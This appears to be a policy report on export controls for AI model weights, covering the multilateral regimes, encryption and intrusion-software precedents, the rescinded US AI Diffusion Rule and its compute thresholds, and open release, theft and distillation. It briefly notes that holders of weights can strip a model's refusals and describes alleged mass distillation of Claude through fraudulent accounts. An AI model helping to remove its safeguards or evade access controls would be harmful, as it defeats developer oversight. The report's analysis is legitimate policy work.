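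A file of weights is probably not software, because the weights are numbers and the instructions are in the code that runs them. It fits better under technology. The clubs' examples of technical data include models and tables, although the drafters almost certainly meant engineering models.

Whether weights are classed as technology or software affects which exclusions are available. A university might claim the exclusion for basic research only if weights are technology, and a developer might claim the one for mass-market products only if they are software. Only the public-domain exclusion covers both, and it would exempt open-weight models whose licences let anyone pass them on. This is less certain if the licence restricts redistribution, since that may go beyond ordinary copyright.

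Wassenaar, the NSG and the MTCR control technology, and most software, through a link to another listed item, and the weights of a general-purpose chatbot have no such link. Nobody needs them to develop, produce or use an AI chip, because the chip works just as well with other weights. A model trained only to design a listed missile part might qualify, because its weights could be "peculiarly responsible" for the part's performance. That would be much harder to show for a general model that can help with the same part and thousands of other tasks. To control the weights of a general model, a government needs an entry that names them, like the one in the January 2025 US rule, which has since been rescinded.

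The link would have been weak even if weights had counted as technology for using AI hardware, because Wassenaar's 2022 list measures computers by a standard that suits older scientific work. It adds up each processor's peak speed on numbers of at least 64 bits and multiplies it by 0.9 for "vector processors", which handle long rows of numbers at once, or by 0.3 for others. The main entry begins at 70 trillion weighted operations per second. A GB300 performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so even at the higher weight:

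0.9 × 1.3 ≈ 1.2

That is less than 2 per cent of the limit, although the chip falls well within the strictest American control. A full rack of 72 chips might exceed the limit, depending on which weighting factor applies and how the chips share memory. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero. The United States and the EU have since listed AI chips by other measures, and Wassenaar's *Control Lists* page shows that members agreed a newer list in December 2025.

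The 2022 list mentions weights once, in an entry that controls "neural computers", machines whose hardware can adjust the weights of the connections between their components. GPUs do this in software, so the entry probably does not cover them. The weights for one of these rare machines would be more likely to count as controlled technology than the weights of any commercial chatbot.

The lists' controls on skills and training also transfer poorly to model weights. The clubs included them alongside blueprints because a drawing is of limited use to people who cannot carry it out. A government can therefore slow a weapons programme by keeping experienced engineers away from it, even after the drawings have leaked. Using model weights takes much less expertise. A recipient with suitable chips and staff who can run standard software gets most of the model's ability at once, because training has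 already put it into the file. Serving a very large model to millions of people still takes expertise, but a small military or criminal user would not need to do that.

The NSG has a rule on copies that suits weights better. Before approving a transfer, a supplier should obtain an assurance that neither the item nor "any replica thereof" will serve a nuclear explosive programme. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also secure a right of consent over any later transfer of the item or a replica. The NSG wrote these rules for equipment that a buyer might take apart and copy. A licence for weights would be nearly useless if it did not cover copies, because copying a file takes minutes. But a promise about copies is much harder to check for files than for equipment.

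### Encryption, from munition to ordinary product

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and the State Department licensed its export. Companies could easily export mass-market programs only if the keys were no longer than about 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a weaker version abroad. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used idle computers to break the 40-bit encryption on one of its messages in about eight days.

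The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program for email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The US government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not restrict.

The engineer Phil Karn tested this difference between paper and disk. In 1994, the State Department told him that he could freely export a cryptography textbook containing printed source code, but that a disk with the same code was a munition. Anyone abroad could have typed or scanned the code from the book. Karn sued, and a federal judge ruled against him in 1996. An appeals court returned the case to the lower court the next year, after the government had changed the rules.

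Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government was demanding permission before he could speak. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed in 1996. President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department that year, but Patel found the new rules unconstitutional too.

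A federal appeal court upheld her decision by two votes to one in May 1999. It then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a final answer. In a separate suit by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeal court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not strike down the export rules and accepted that the government's interest in what code can do may justify some regulation.

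These cases would help a developer of model weights less than they helped Bernstein. The judges in 1999 relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and they expressly left open the status of object code, the form that a machine runs. Nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code, so weights look more like object code. But researchers do learn from studying weights, so a developer has some basis to argue that publishing them is scientific communication.

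Printing is also no longer a practical way to avoid the controls. At one byte per weight and 1,500 bytes per page, a model with a trillion weights would fill about 670 million pages.

In January 2000 the United States let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length, usually after a technical review. It also allowed exports of published encryption source code if the publisher notified the government. Since 2021 publishers have had to send that notice only for non-standard encryption.

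Wassenaar's members also loosened their controls on encryption. In 1998 they agreed to free mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits, and two years later they removed that limit. Wassenaar still lists products that use keys longer than 56 bits for the most common type of encryption, which covers practically every modern phone and browser, but exemptions release most of them. A mass-market product is exempt if anyone can buy it, the user cannot easily change its encryption, and the seller will give the authorities details on request. Encryption used only for purposes such as digital signatures, copy protection or banking is also exempt, as is published software.

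A 56-bit key has been insecure since at least 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. Wassenaar has kept the threshold, so the exemptions now determine what companies can sell. A fixed threshold for model weights would probably become outdated even faster, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability.

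Encryption software was also easier to reproduce than model weights are. A competent programmer in Finland or Israel could write a strong encryption program from a published description, so American controls mainly reduced American firms' sales. Someone with a description of a leading AI model would still need thousands of chips and a great deal of money to produce the weights. Controls on closed weights could therefore deny a competitor more than encryption controls did, at least until a comparable open-weight model appears.

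### Intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar added controls on hacking tools, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The members first had to define "intrusion software" without including every program that security specialists use.

The definition covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that the device carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and tools that find lost devices.

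Wassenaar members listed the systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software. They did not list intrusion software itself. If they had, the owner of an infected phone might have become an exporter by taking it abroad. The technology entry is a useful precedent for model weights because it controls knowledge of how to make something that is not itself on the list.

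Security researchers objected that the technology entry covered much of their ordinary work. Researchers often show that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to make a device run instructions supplied from outside. A good exploit also defeats the device's protections, so it can meet both parts of the definition. A researcher in Canada who explained an exploit to a software maker in France might have been exporting controlled technology.

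The public-domain exclusion made this worse. The researcher could avoid the control by publishing everything at once, which would also inform criminals, but might need a licence to warn the software maker privately while it prepared a fix. Controls on weights could create the same problem. A developer could post its weights publicly without a licence, yet need one to send them confidentially to a foreign laboratory for safety testing.

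In May 2015, BIS proposed American rules that would have required licences for exports to nearly every country except Canada. BIS expected to refuse applications for products that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that the software maker does not yet know about. Similar tools are used by penetration testers, who are paid by companies to find weaknesses in the companies' systems by attacking them.

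BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences, because its security staff in different countries discuss such flaws constantly. The comments also showed that the proposal would mostly burden companies outside the surveillance trade. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of legal uncertainty about Wassenaar's rules. BIS dropped the proposal, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate the entries.

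List changes require consensus, so agreement took until December 2017. The members replaced "operation" and "communication" with the narrower phrase "command and control", which better describes the equipment that runs a spyware campaign. They also exempted software that only installs authorised updates and technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

These last exemptions apply to technology but not to the listed software, and they cover only exchanges with people responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the repair. A researcher who sends an exploit to a colleague out of curiosity may still need a licence. National authorities keep the right to check whether an exchange qualifies.

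The revision was a clear improvement because it protected cooperation between defenders without lifting controls on the spyware industry. A similar exemption for model weights could cover transfers to accredited safety testers, but it would need stricter conditions. A tester who receives the weights has the entire model, while an exploit loses much of its value once the software maker fixes the flaw.

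### How national laws differ

The EU added the intrusion-software entries to its list at the end of 2014. BIS adopted the revised version only in October 2021, with a new exemption for many security exports, and the rule took effect in March 2022. For more than seven years, European companies needed licences for products that American export law did not list in the same way.

Governments also differ on what counts as sending software or knowledge abroad, which specialists call an intangible transfer of technology. All four main export control regimes, including the Australia Group, require controls on these transfers in "more or less uniform wording", according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Wassenaar Arrangement asks members to make their laws cover transfers "irrespective of the way in which the transfer takes place", including at least those by electronic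 media, fax and telephone. Under an older understanding, governments are expected to control intangible technology only "as far as the scope of their legislation will allow".

States that agree on this principle differ considerably in how they apply it. By 2005, reviews within the EU had found that member states had difficulty applying the rules on electronic transfers. SIPRI's *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-proliferation Efforts* (2018) describes intangible transfers as hard to detect and monitor. Customs officers can inspect physical shipments but seldom see email attachments, and a company may not know that an employee has sent one.

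The differences are greater for cloud storage. Suppose a developer keeps a backup of controlled weights on a server in Singapore, and nobody there can read the backup. Since 2016, American rules have not treated sending controlled technology or software abroad as an export if it is unclassified, encrypted from end to end to an approved standard, and not deliberately stored in Russia or a Country Group D:5 state. The EU regulation has no equivalent clause, so a European developer depends more on its national authority's interpretation.

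The EU defines an export to include making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the EU. If a company in Frankfurt puts controlled weights on its own server and gives a customer in Beijing permission to download them, it may have exported them before the customer downloads anything. Under American law, the answer would depend on the transfer of the password and on what the company knew the customer would do with it.

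States disagree even more about software that customers use but never download. WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025) reports SIPRI's finding that governments differ in how they apply export controls to such services, which affects when they require licences and how they enforce the controls. A spyware company could therefore host its product in a country that does not treat remote access as an export. An AI developer could do the same with a closed-weight model, even if every member of Wassenaar had agreed to add the weights to the control list.

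The clubs are trying to narrow these differences through advice. SIPRI researchers Héau and Brockmann studied violations involving missile software and technology and recommended ways for the MTCR to strengthen its work on intangible transfers. In July 2025 the NSG endorsed a guide to controlling such transfers, which is on its *Good Practices* page. Such advice can help officials who already have the legal power to act, but it cannot make a government treat an upload or a hosted program as an export.

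## Model weights as an export-controlled item

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included an entry for model weights that never took practical effect. The text is still worth reading closely because its drafters had to decide which models to control, who may hold them and how to treat modified versions.

### Why weights are harder to control than chips

When a company ships a chip, it has one fewer, and only a few factories can make more. Model weights are different because a developer that sends them abroad keeps the original. Both the developer and the recipient can then make more copies at almost no cost, and nobody can recall them.

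Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and each takes up 8 bits:

10¹² × 8 bits = 8 × 10¹² bits, or about 1 terabyte

A link carrying 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a data centre, moves that file in about 13 minutes:

(8 × 10¹²) ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds

Producing the weights file takes far longer. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ 16-bit operations, which was the training threshold for the American control.

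Limits on quantity make sense for chips but not for weights. A country with twice as many chips can do about twice as much training, but a second copy of the weights adds almost nothing to the first. The Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allowed most countries a total of 790 million TPP of chips each through the end of 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. BIS set no quota for weights and wrote that the risks from "even one case of diversion are extreme".

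The holder of the weights still needs chips to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them. In practice it would take two servers of eight, which leaves some memory for users' requests. Four GB300s, with 288 gigabytes each, would also be enough. A Chinese company could rent up to about 760 H100s in a foreign data centre without reaching the threshold in § 744.24, enough to run 47 copies of the model at once. The November 2026 rule makes it much harder to train a large model on rented chips, but it does little to stop someone who already has the weights from running the model.

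The holder also needs engineers who can spread the model across several chips, connect it to other software and fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. These engineers can also remove the safeguards that developers build in against requests for help with weapons, which BIS noted is easier with access to the weights. The original developer can stop supplying updates, but that mainly hurts a company competing for customers. An old model may be enough for a weapons programme with one fixed task.

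### Software, technology or neither

BIS described AI models as "software programs" in the preamble to the Diffusion Rule, but it listed their weights as technology, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. An ECCN identifies an entry on the US control list. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, while a software entry would have had a D in place of the E. The two descriptions are compatible because a model includes code as well as weights.

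Under ECRA, the best argument for calling weights "technology" is that they are necessary to use another item, the model's code, which gives meaningless answers without trained weights. ECRA's definition does not require that a person read the information. This responds to the obvious objection that Congress had in mind know-how that helps a person work with a product, and that nobody reads weights to learn how to operate the code.

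Weights are also arguably software, because they run together with code, and changing them changes what the computer does, much as changing a program would. A lawyer might argue that they are neither software nor technology, only data that a program processes, like digital photographs. That would have been a serious problem for BIS, because ECRA defines an item as a commodity, software or technology, and a data file is hardly a commodity. But the argument is too broad, since it would also exempt engineering tables from control.

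Technology is the better label for model weights, though it makes them subject to the rule on deemed exports. BIS avoided most of the dispute over definitions by writing an entry that specifically covered "parameters", meaning any value learned during training. Exporters therefore did not have to work out whether the weights were necessary for some other listed product.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

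The entry applied to the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The count included the initial training and all later training, but not the work of collecting and selecting data. BIS gave a worked example for a simple network with N parameters. Each piece of training data takes 2N operations on the way forward through the network and 4N on the way back, when the computer calculates how to adjust the weights. For D pieces of data, the total is:

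Operations = 6 × N × D

In a language model, D is the number of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every token would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. If a trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion per token, training it on the same 17 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the threshold, though its file would still be one terabyte.

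BIS foresaw that a developer might keep a model's count of training operations low by using a larger model to produce the training data. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations involved unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train a small model, and a third of that training uses text from the developer's own closed model, which took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The total is at least 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the small model needs a licence, although neither model would have reached the threshold alone.

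**Open weights and fine-tuned models.** The entry excluded published weights, however much training the model had received. BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10²⁶ operations and judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for now. A company could also fine-tune an open model and keep the result private without a licence, up to a limit. This limit was 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations in the preamble but 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the entry itself, which would have governed. A higher limit could apply as open models improved.

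Closed models got no such allowance. If a developer trained one with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10²⁵, the finished version would be over the threshold.

**Exclusion for closed models.** The entry excluded a closed model if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take, using the best published methods, to match the most capable open model. BIS did not want to require licenses for models that offered nothing beyond what anyone could download. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would not be controlled. The allowance for fine-tuning open models would also rise to a quarter of the 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 7.5 × 10²⁵.

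BIS described this exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but it shared the main threshold's weakness of measuring training operations instead of ability. A developer with better secret methods could train a model well ahead of every open one and still qualify for the exclusion.

### Who could receive the weights

The licence requirement applied worldwide, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 other places. These were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members. Such a company could hold controlled weights anywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5. Companies from everywhere else, including India, Israel, Singapore and the other 17 EU members, needed a licence and faced a presumption of denial. One passage of the preamble applied that presumption to every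 application, but the regulation limited it to these companies.

The exception also required the company to store the file in a facility that met the baseline security obligations BIS had written for approved data centres, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains. Those obligations were to apply from 15 January 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule, which was a long delay for a control meant mainly to prevent a single leak.

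An American company could therefore have kept its model in a secure data centre in Johor, while a Malaysian company nearby could not have obtained the weights without a licence. The Malaysian company could still have queried the model, because BIS put no new restrictions on access through a developer's service.

The rule also extended US jurisdiction to weights that foreign companies produced outside the United States using chips listed under US export controls. It adapted the foreign direct product rule, treating the data centre as the factory, the chips as its major components and the weights as its product. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on uncontrolled chips would not have removed it from US jurisdiction.

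A control on the finished weights would have changed the outcome for the developer in Beijing. If it had trained a closed model above the threshold on rented chips in Osaka, it would have needed a licence to download the weights to China, and BIS would presumably have refused. The same would have been true if it had rented the chips in Oregon, even though § 744.24 probably does not restrict that rental.

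BIS also gave providers some responsibility. A company renting out computing power to train a 4E091 model was supposed to treat a customer from outside the 19 favoured places as a warning sign and ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. Buyers who obtained chips under the rule's licence exception had to certify that they would not rent them to such customers to train a 4E091 model without BIS's permission. So BIS already had a plan for very large rentals in January 2025, but only for those that produced a model above the threshold.

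### Removal, and what remains

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster, though the weights entry was only a small part of a rule that also rationed chips. The entry stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that the rule had "never been enforced". There are therefore no licence decisions or penalties from which to judge how the control would have worked.

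No government now appears to control the weights of general-purpose models by name. China has restricted exports of some personalised recommendation technology since 2020. These restrictions may cover the weights of a video app's ranking model, but China does not appear to list weights separately.

Some indirect controls remain in the United States. The H200 licence conditions restrict transfers of weights from the facilities that receive those chips, and an exporter may need a licence to send even an unlisted item to an embargoed country, a blacklisted company or a weapons programme. But an American developer could probably sell the weights of its best closed model to an ordinary commercial company in Beijing without a licence, even though it would need one to sell that company a single GB300 to run part of the model. The law does little to prevent such a sale, though developers have strong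 commercial reasons not to make one.

### Testing the threshold

BIS called the number of training operations a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do. It had some evidence for this, since models built in the same way generally improve with more computation. But developers keep changing how they build models. If the computation needed for the same ability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later.

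Figures from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, suggest that the threshold was already missing much of the frontier. Its chief science officer addressed the subject in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figures include the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), so the result does not come from omitting them.

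Another participant in the discussion, Vladimir Nesov, thought the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed the threshold. Some smaller models might also have needed a licence if Anthropic had trained them heavily on text from a larger closed model, because BIS would have counted the larger model's training too. The figures show that, by the basic count, an exporter could have sent out several very capable models without a licence, but they do not prove that every Claude model below 10²⁶ would have fallen outside 4E091.

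Signs of the problem had appeared by March 2025, two months before exporters were due to comply with the rule. Anthropic said that month that its new Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

A newer model does not always take more computation to train than an older one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop partly to OpenAI's decision to put more effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. Post-training offered better returns at the time. A training compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

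BIS could have lowered the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. That would have covered more of the important models, but also many ordinary ones, and the threshold would soon have needed lowering again. BIS had rejected a lower figure because models below 10²⁶ were already in use around the world and foreign developers could supply them. That was a sensible reason to exempt the models of 2024, but a poor one to exempt a much stronger model trained in 2026 with no more computation.

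### Compute, capability or named models

A government could base the control on what a model can do, or simply name the models it wants to license.

| Trigger | When the exporter knows | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | During training, from its own records | The exporter, by counting | Misses models trained efficiently |
| Capability | After testing the finished model | The exporter or an official tester | Results depend on the tests and the effort put into them |
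| Named model | When the government gives notice | The government | The government must know about the model in time |

The main advantage of counting operations is that developers can tell early whether they will need a licence, because they usually set a computation budget before training starts. Officials can also check the count against records of the chips and hours used, without running the model.

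A capability trigger is more closely tied to the reason for the control. If officials worry about cyberattacks, they can test whether a model finds and exploits software flaws. But a developer that wants to avoid a licence has little reason to test thoroughly, and better instructions or tools can raise a model's score without changing its weights. The tests should also cover a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may look harmless in an ordinary test, and a recipient of the weights can remove the refusals.

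In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He wanted to slow development, but the measure could also be used for export controls. It would have an advantage over counting operations because it would capture improvements in prediction from more efficient methods. Kaplan points out that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems by trial and feedback. Weights exported after that stage could be far more useful than their pretraining loss suggested.

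A capability trigger also has to move as open models improve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities in October 2026. If the government lifted controls on every closed model that an open one had matched, a new model might need a licence for only about half a year. The licence requirement would be even less useful if the licensing office took several months over each application.

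BIS could control specific models by name, without having to find a perfect measure. It did something similar with chips in August 2022, when it wrote to Nvidia to require licences for sales of the A100 and H100 to China, more than a month before it published general rules. Only a few companies train frontier models, so officials could keep track of most of them. A notice that names models would also have to cover modified versions, or a developer could fine-tune a listed model slightly and export it under another name.

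The weakness is that a developer may finish a model and send copies to several countries before officials have heard of it, and a licence requirement imposed afterwards cannot bring them back. Compute would be more useful here as an early warning than as the test for a licence. A developer that planned to use more than, say, 10²⁵ operations could be required to notify the government and let it test the model before any weights went abroad. Officials could then name the few models that needed a licence and allow the rest to be exported without one. This would still miss a very efficient model below the notification threshold, but that threshold can be much lower if it triggers only a notice rather than a presumption of denial.

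## Open release, theft and distillation as limits on weight controls

A licence requirement for model weights works only when someone who holds the files asks permission to send them abroad. Export controls can do much less when a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, a thief copies them, or a competitor trains its own model on the original model's answers.

### How far open models trail closed ones

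In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly three to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of the year on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap in scores was similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer for some narrower skills. It was about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and almost as long in cyber capabilities.

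Some of these figures may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private results are probably more reliable, because a model can learn a public test's questions during training.

Measuring the lag in months can also obscure how far ahead the leading model is. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of difficult tests, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). But the best closed model had already scored 60.

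The remaining gap may not matter for many users. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth.

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. Z.AI, also called Zhipu, makes the GLM series, Moonshot makes Kimi, and Alibaba makes Qwen. American companies publish open weights too. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first model in October 2026.

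### What a control could do about publication

Wassenaar can do little to restrict these releases, because China is not a member and the arrangement's control lists exempt material in the public domain. The United States could try to act alone. In the Diffusion Rule, it claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign companies trained on listed chips. That claim might have covered Kimi K3, if Moonshot trained it on GB300s in Thailand, but the rule exempted published weights. Without the exemption, BIS could have punished Moonshot after the release but could not have recalled the files. The threat of losing access to American chips might still deter a developer from publishing its next model.

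The Chinese government is much better placed to stop these releases, since it could require its own companies to get permission before publishing.

Chip controls still limit what people can do with model weights once they have them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running one copy at 8 bits per parameter requires at least five servers with eight H100s each.

Congress has concentrated on restricting federal use of Chinese models. Zhou reports that the China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October 2026, would stop federal agencies from using them or buying software built on them. The Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department and extend it to models substantially derived from the banned ones, including by distillation. Neither bill would stop anyone abroad from downloading the weights.

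In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the US government not to restrict American developers from publishing model weights yet, but to monitor open weights for signs of danger.

Open models are useful for research because scientists can examine and change their internal workings, and can repeat one another's experiments on a version that nobody can withdraw. Supervised access to closed weights would preserve some of these benefits, but the developer would choose who could study its model. Open weights also let other people remove a model's safeguards. Limiting researchers to supervised access seems reasonable for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but not for an ordinary one.

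Open weights also help competition, because small companies can build products without depending on a few closed developers. Some supporters have a commercial interest in this argument. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more companies run their own models. A licence requirement limited to the strongest models would not affect most of this competition, but it could push customers towards Chinese models if American companies offered nothing comparable.

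The free-speech argument is strongest against a rule that requires permission to publish. American export rules already exempt published software, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links that exemption to First Amendment values. But the encryption cases do not prevent a court from upholding a narrow restriction on weights.

Finally, a control may be futile if foreign users can download an equally good model elsewhere. This is a good reason not to control models that are no better than the best open ones. It hardly supports letting a developer publish a closed model that is well ahead of them, since nobody else could supply an equally good one for several months. Controlling that first release might give software companies time to fix flaws that the model could find.

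### Theft and the security of weights

Export licensing relies on exporters who want to obey the law. A foreign intelligence service that steals weights will not apply for a licence, and if its officers remain abroad, American prosecutors can seldom bring them to trial. Mahmood told a House committee in written testimony that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods to steal American AI.

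If exporting weights required a licence, sending stolen weights abroad could break export law as well as theft law. The extra charge might make little difference, because stealing trade secrets is already a serious crime. Federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That case did not depend on an export control on weights.

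A control would be more useful against people who handle the weights after the theft. The EAR forbid anyone to store, use or service an item subject to the regulations if they know it was exported illegally. A cloud provider that knowingly hosted a stolen model could then be liable, even if it had no part in the theft.

Preventing theft depends mostly on the developer's security. The most detailed public framework is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues. It proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

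| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states' cyber agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The RAND researchers assumed that an operation of the last kind might have a budget of up to $1 billion. They recommended keeping few copies of the weights, limiting how many people have access, and hiring outside specialists to test the defences. They thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the fifth level.

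Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said they should stop most non-state attackers but did not claim that they would stop the most capable states. The measures include a limit on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take days instead of minutes:

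(8 × 10¹²) ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

That gives the company much longer to notice a theft and stop it.

BIS tried to use export law to improve security by requiring companies to protect the weights they held abroad under the licence exception for 4E091. But the condition did not cover weights that stayed on a server in California, because keeping them there is not an export. A government that wants developers to protect every copy also needs a domestic security law.

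### What American companies and officials allege about distillation

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. This does not transfer the stronger model's weights. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, a practice that Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls legitimate. The dispute is over competitors who distil a model without permission, often through false accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

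Suspicions of distillation date back to at least 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare reported that Google had described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model.

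Anthropic then told senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave higher figures for Alibaba and several other companies. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

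| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not all of these exchanges were used as training examples for a student model. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, so counting suspicious accounts would miss some of its activity.

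The US government made similar accusations. In April the White House published a memo on "industrial-scale" campaigns, and the State Department asked its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments, according to TechRadar. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

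None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, The Next Web reports. DeepSeek said in 2025, in material accompanying its *Nature* paper on the R1 model, that it had not deliberately included answers from OpenAI's models in the late stage of its base model's training, although web pages it collected might have contained some. China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

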